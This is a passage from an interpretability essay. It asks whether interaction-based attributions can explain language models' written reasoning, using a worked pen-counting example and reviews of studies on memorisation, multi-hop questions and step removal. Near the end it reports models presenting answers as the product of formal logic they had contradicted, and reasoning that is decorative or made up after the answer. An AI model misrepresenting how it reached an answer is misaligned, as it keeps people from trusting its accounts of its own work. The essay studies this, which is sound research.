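The audit couldn't test this, at least with the prompt it documents. That prompt ends with "Briefly answer the specific charge in one word. Answer: The specific charge is", so the model has to name the charge immediately, without writing any reasoning. The audit gives this prompt for the two legal models, whereas the results on order come from Qwen and DeepSeek, which may have had other instructions. But the formula for the output score includes only the tokens of the target answer, so it doesn't measure any reasoning before them.

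The order of an interaction is also a poor guide to the number of reasoning steps. If a prompt asks whether 7,919 is prime and the number is treated as one input phrase, its effect has order one, although checking the answer by division takes 23 steps. Conversely, a rule that a form is valid only if all ten boxes are ticked produces an interaction of order ten, but a person can check the form at a glance.

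When models do write out their reasoning, it can make a large difference. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) analyses mathematics and multiple-choice questions that the model gets wrong without its written steps, keeping only cases where the steps raise its confidence in the correct answer by at least 50 percentage points. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) gave hard mathematics problems to one of the models from the legal audit, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and its responses averaged 144 sentences. Explaining a one-word charge can't show how the model uses reasoning of that length.

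### Three ways to mask a reasoned answer

A researcher who wants to explain such an answer has to decide what to mask and what to do with the written steps.

| What the researcher masks | Written steps | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases in the prompt | stay as they were | Which parts of the prompt does the model still use once the reasoning is written? |
| Some of the written steps | the others stay | Which steps does the model use to give its final answer? |
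| Phrases in the prompt | the model writes new ones | Which parts of the prompt influence the answer, including through the reasoning? |

Whether the researcher keeps the written steps fixed or has the model write new ones can change how much a phrase seems to matter. Suppose a model is given the problem "Dana has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5 pens. How many are left?" It writes "3 × 4 = 12", then "12 − 5 = 7", and answers "7". If the researcher masks "3 boxes" but keeps both lines, the model can copy the 7, so the phrase seems to have almost no effect. If the model has to write new steps, it no longer has the number of boxes, and the effect is large. Both results are correct, but only the second shows that the answer depends on the number of boxes. Similarly, a legal audit that kept the written reasoning fixed could miss the influence of Bob's shovel on the judgment of Andy if the reasoning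 had already taken the shovel into account.

With the steps held fixed, the researcher also has to choose which text to score. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues score the whole original output by its perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is per token. This works for short answers, but the responses in *Thought Anchors* averaged 4,208 tokens, and a one-token final answer would make up about 0.02% of a response that long. The interactions would then mostly explain the wording of the reasoning, so scoring the final answer separately would be better.

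Letting the model write new steps takes much more computation, because the steps vary from run to run and each masked prompt has to be run many times. Ten phrases give 1,024 masked prompts, so running each one 100 times produces 102,400 complete responses. At the average response length in *Thought Anchors*, that is about 431 million tokens.

Even this many runs would leave a lot of noise. If the score is the share of runs that end in the target answer, the standard error of an AND effect is up to 0.10 for two phrases, 0.20 for four and 1.6 for all ten, although the share only ranges from 0 to 1. The method could detect strong effects of single phrases and pairs, but its estimates of high-order effects would be meaningless.

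### Two steps and four scores

Masking the steps is cheaper, because the model only has to read the remaining text and give a probability for the answer. However, the resulting interactions don't show how the steps came about. Suppose the scores for "7" in the pen problem are as follows:

| Steps kept | Output score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "3 × 4 = 12" | 1 |
| "12 − 5 = 7" | 5 |
| both | 5 |

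With AND interactions alone, the multiplication has an effect of 1, the subtraction has an effect of 5, and the pair has an effect of 5 − 1 − 5 + 0 = −1. The pair's effect is negative because the multiplication is redundant once the subtraction is present, although the −1 seems to suggest that the two steps interfere with each other.

Allowing OR interactions gives a neater result. The simplest explanation then has an effect of 4 for the subtraction and an OR interaction of 1 between the two steps, which correctly describes the redundancy. But neither explanation shows that the model derived the subtraction from the multiplication, which supplied the 12.

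No analysis of these four scores could show whether a model needs the multiplication to work out the subtraction, because two very different models could produce the same scores. Suppose one model does need it, and writes the correct subtraction in 90% of runs when the multiplication is there but in only 20% when it isn't. Another model computes the answer before writing either line and doesn't use the written multiplication, so it writes the correct subtraction in 90% of runs either way.

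To tell the two models apart, a researcher can remove the multiplication and let each model continue. If a run without the subtraction gets the score in the table, the average score falls from 4.6 to 1.0 for the model that needs the multiplication, but only to 4.5 for the other model.

### Memorisation and in-context reasoning

*Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt by Zhang's group to study reasoning with interactions. The researchers split each prompt into a premise and a question. In one example, the premise is "Caren works as a teacher" and the question is "Emily is the colleague of Caren. Emily works as a", which the model should complete with "teacher". They extracted interactions among words in the question, with and without the premise. They also changed names, paraphrased the premise or added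 irrelevant facts to create nine variants of each prompt that were supposed to be logically equivalent.

They then split every interaction effect into three parts:

- Foundational memorisation is the effect when the model sees only the question.
- In-context reasoning is the average effect across the original prompt and its variants, minus the effect for the question alone.
- Chaotic memorisation is the effect in the original prompt minus that average.

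Suppose "Emily" and "works" together have an effect of 0.5 without the premise, 1.5 on average across the ten versions, and 1.6 in the original. The three parts are then 0.5, 1.0 and 0.1, which add up to 1.6. To compare models, Lou and colleagues added up the strengths of each part over ten such prompts. The last column below is 100 minus the sum of their two published percentages.

| Model | In-context reasoning | Chaotic memorisation | Foundational memorisation |
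|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 39.12% | 7.37% | 53.51% |
| LLaMA-7B | 42.82% | 7.57% | 49.61% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45.24% | 7.81% | 46.95% |

The premise mostly weakened existing interactions, especially high-order ones, and strengthened or reversed a few low-order ones. Lou and colleagues interpret this as the model using the premise to filter out irrelevant memories.

"Reasoning" here means any consistent change caused by the premise. A model that copied the only occupation in the prompt would also complete the sentence with "teacher", and the measure would count that change as reasoning. The study masks only words in the question, so the premise is either present or absent as a whole, and the results can't show how a model combines several facts in a premise. The answer is the next word, so the model writes no intermediate steps.

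The percentages are also hard to interpret, because a higher reasoning share does not necessarily mean better reasoning. If the premise reduces an effect from 2 to 0, the measure records a memorisation effect of 2 and a reasoning effect of −2, so half of the strength counts as reasoning even though the interaction has disappeared. If a premise replaced all the interactions with unrelated ones of similar size, the reasoning share would typically be about 59%, ignoring chaotic effects.

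Some of the variants are not logically equivalent either. In one original prompt, Julia is having a birthday party, Anna is leaving work early, and the question is whom Anna plans to visit. A variant adds that Julia invited Anna and that they are good friends, which makes the answer much more obvious.

Lou and colleagues also used an interaction to mislead a model. In the prompt, Emily is a pianist's apprentice, and the model completed "Emily plays the" with "piano". They attributed 76% of the interaction between "Emily" and "plays" to memorisation. When they replaced Emily with Joshua Bell, the model answered "violin". Joshua Bell is a famous violinist, so the new name introduced a relevant fact. The test shows that background knowledge can override a premise, but it doesn't confirm that the model had a particular association between Emily and the piano.

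### Questions that combine several facts

The Berkeley group's experiments with HotpotQA come closer to multi-step problems. People have labelled the sentences needed for each HotpotQA answer, and Kang and colleagues checked how well the ten strongest interactions matched these labels. The interactions found by SPEX matched better than those found by Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf when these two methods were limited to combinations of up to three sentences. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-sentence interaction contained exactly the three sentences people had labelled.

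That example counts against the idea that models use only local patterns, since the model combined information from separate sentences in a long text. The overall measure is weaker evidence. It is the share of sentences in each interaction that have a label, so an interaction with only one sentence gets the maximum score if that sentence is labelled. A method could therefore score well without finding any combinations. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* raises the related problem that the labels form a flat set, which doesn't distinguish AND from OR interactions.

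The prompts also told the model to keep its answers as short as possible, so these experiments show which facts the model combined but not whether it did so in several steps.

GPT-4o mini also couldn't reason in writing when it answered a variant of the trolley problem, because the instructions demanded one word and warned that any other answer would be marked incorrect. In this variant, the trolley is heading away from five people, and the model has to judge whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true. It wrongly chose "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two uses of "trolley", which suggests that the model was answering the famous version, in which the trolley is heading towards the people. This diagnosis is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show whether the interaction would disappear if the model could write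 out its reasoning first.

### Removing and rewriting steps

Other researchers have studied written reasoning without computing AND or OR interactions. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten problems that the DeepSeek model solved 25% to 75% of the time and collected one correct and one incorrect response to each. They measured how important individual sentences were in two ways.

The researchers measured each sentence's influence on the answer in two ways. First, they interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, 100 times per sentence. Calculations changed these answers most. Second, they had the model continue from each point 100 times, both with the original sentence and with a newly written one in its place. They kept only the replacements that differed in meaning and compared the final answers. By this measure, planning and expressions of doubt, such as going back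 to recheck something, mattered more than calculations.

One problem that shows the difference asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies the number of digits, five, by four and gets 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, only three digits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model sets out to convert the number to decimal instead, which leads to the correct answer, 19. Accuracy rises sharply when the model continues from this sentence, but the sentence doesn't seem to matter when the model has to answer immediately, because it hasn't done the calculation yet. Like the multiplication in the pen problem, the sentence is important because of the steps it leads to.

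Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time, which prevents it from using that sentence directly, and measured how much its predictions for each later sentence changed. This gives the direction of influence, which an interaction between two steps does not. The results correlated only moderately with those from rewriting sentences, averaging 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because rewriting also captures indirect effects, but it means that neither method can replace the other.

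They note that their analysis doesn't fully handle sentences with several independent sufficient causes. If either of two earlier calculations is enough to reach a conclusion, removing just one doesn't change it, so both look unimportant. OR interactions are designed for such cases, so they could help here.

### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

A model may have the answer before it writes any steps. *MicroLens* (2026) tests this on Gemma-3-4B-it by translating the model's internal state at each word of the question into a ranked list of words. For a question about the capital of the country where a celebrity was born, "Canberra" ranks first at the question mark, in layer 25 of 34, before the model writes "Australia" in its reasoning. The model seems to have combined two facts in this example without writing anything, so even a one-word answer can involve more than one step. However,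 finding the word inside the model doesn't prove that it is later used to produce the answer.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) finds that Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 respond to the content of their reasoning as well as to its position in the text. But it also describes some of Qwen3-8B's reasoning as decorative, meaning that the model reads it but the answer doesn't depend on it. Masking these steps could therefore still produce interactions, even though the model would reach the same answer without them.

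Models may reach wrong answers differently from right ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) samples 50 continuations from each step and counts how often they reach the same final answer. In incorrect responses from a model that doesn't think at length before answering, the decisive step is most often the one that states the final answer. The paper suggests that the model often makes up the answer at the end instead of building towards it. If so, interactions among the earlier steps would explain little about the mistake.

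Steps that contain the answer are a problem for any masking method. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) gives models reasoning text with and without the final answer and finds that their performance depends mainly on whether the answer is visible. In the pen problem, the subtraction has a large effect partly because it contains the 7. A researcher could test how much of the effect comes from copying by replacing the 7 with a blank, so that the line reads "12 − 5 =".

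Legal reasoning has the same problems. Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate contract clauses into formal logic and then work out the answer itself. Its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 63.1% when it answered directly and 74.5% when the Z3 solver worked from the formal statements. But all five models in the study sometimes contradicted the solver while presenting their answers as the result of formal reasoning, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that the models followed the logic they had written.

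Raina and colleagues found that GPT 5.4's analyses of human rights cases were complete in structure but shallow in substance. A prompt written by experts made the reasoning more comprehensive but didn't make the predictions more accurate. The reasoning may have little influence on the prediction, or the extra reasoning may have covered points that didn't matter to the outcome.

### What a stability test would measure

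Nobody seems to have published an AND-OR analysis of full reasoning traces. Bogdan and colleagues cite a 2023 post by Leo Gao that applies Shapley values to chains of thought. In the pen problem, Shapley values would give 0.5 to the multiplication and 4.5 to the subtraction. These values don't show the redundancy or the order of the steps. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) estimates how likely each step is to be necessary and sufficient for the answer, and removes steps that contribute little. The method is meant to produce shorter examples for prompts, not to find interactions.

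An AND-OR analysis would be feasible if it masked the steps and left the prompt intact. For a 144-sentence response grouped into ten blocks, it would require 1,024 runs. If each sentence were its own unit, the budgets used for ProxySPEX would come to about 2,100 to 8,300 runs. Each run would need only a short answer, because the model wouldn't have to write new reasoning.

Finding out whether the interactions are stable is harder. The same model can solve a problem with different steps each time, so an explanation of one response may not apply to the next. A good test would collect, for each of a few dozen problems, perhaps 20 responses that reach the same answer. Because the prompt stays the same, a researcher could hold each response fixed and extract interactions among the same ten phrases in the prompt. The main result would be the share of strong interactions that recur with the same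 sign across responses.

This share needs the same two controls as a comparison between models. Repeating the extraction on a single response would show how much variation comes from the program, and shuffling the ten phrases in one list would show how much overlap to expect by chance.

Comparing interactions among the steps is harder, because the steps must first be matched across responses. Bogdan and colleagues match sentences with similar embeddings, but their threshold is the median similarity in their data, so about half of all sentence pairs count as a match. That may be good enough for averages, but a stability test needs a stricter rule. Otherwise, an interaction could seem to recur in another response when it actually involves different steps. People could check a sample of the matches by hand.

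The test should also include changes after which a sound explanation ought to still hold, such as new names, irrelevant facts and one long step split into two. If splitting "3 × 4 = 12, so 12 − 5 = 7" into two sentences changed the interactions completely, they would depend more on punctuation than on reasoning.

Finally, the researcher could compare these interactions with those measured when the model writes new steps. The comparison would cover only single phrases and pairs, because the noise is too high for larger combinations. In the pen problem, "3 boxes" should have little effect when the original steps are kept and a large effect when the model writes new ones. A model that had worked out the answer before writing anything would show the same pattern, so the researcher would also have to remove the multiplication step and let the model continue. If the model needs that step, it should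 then get the answer wrong more often.
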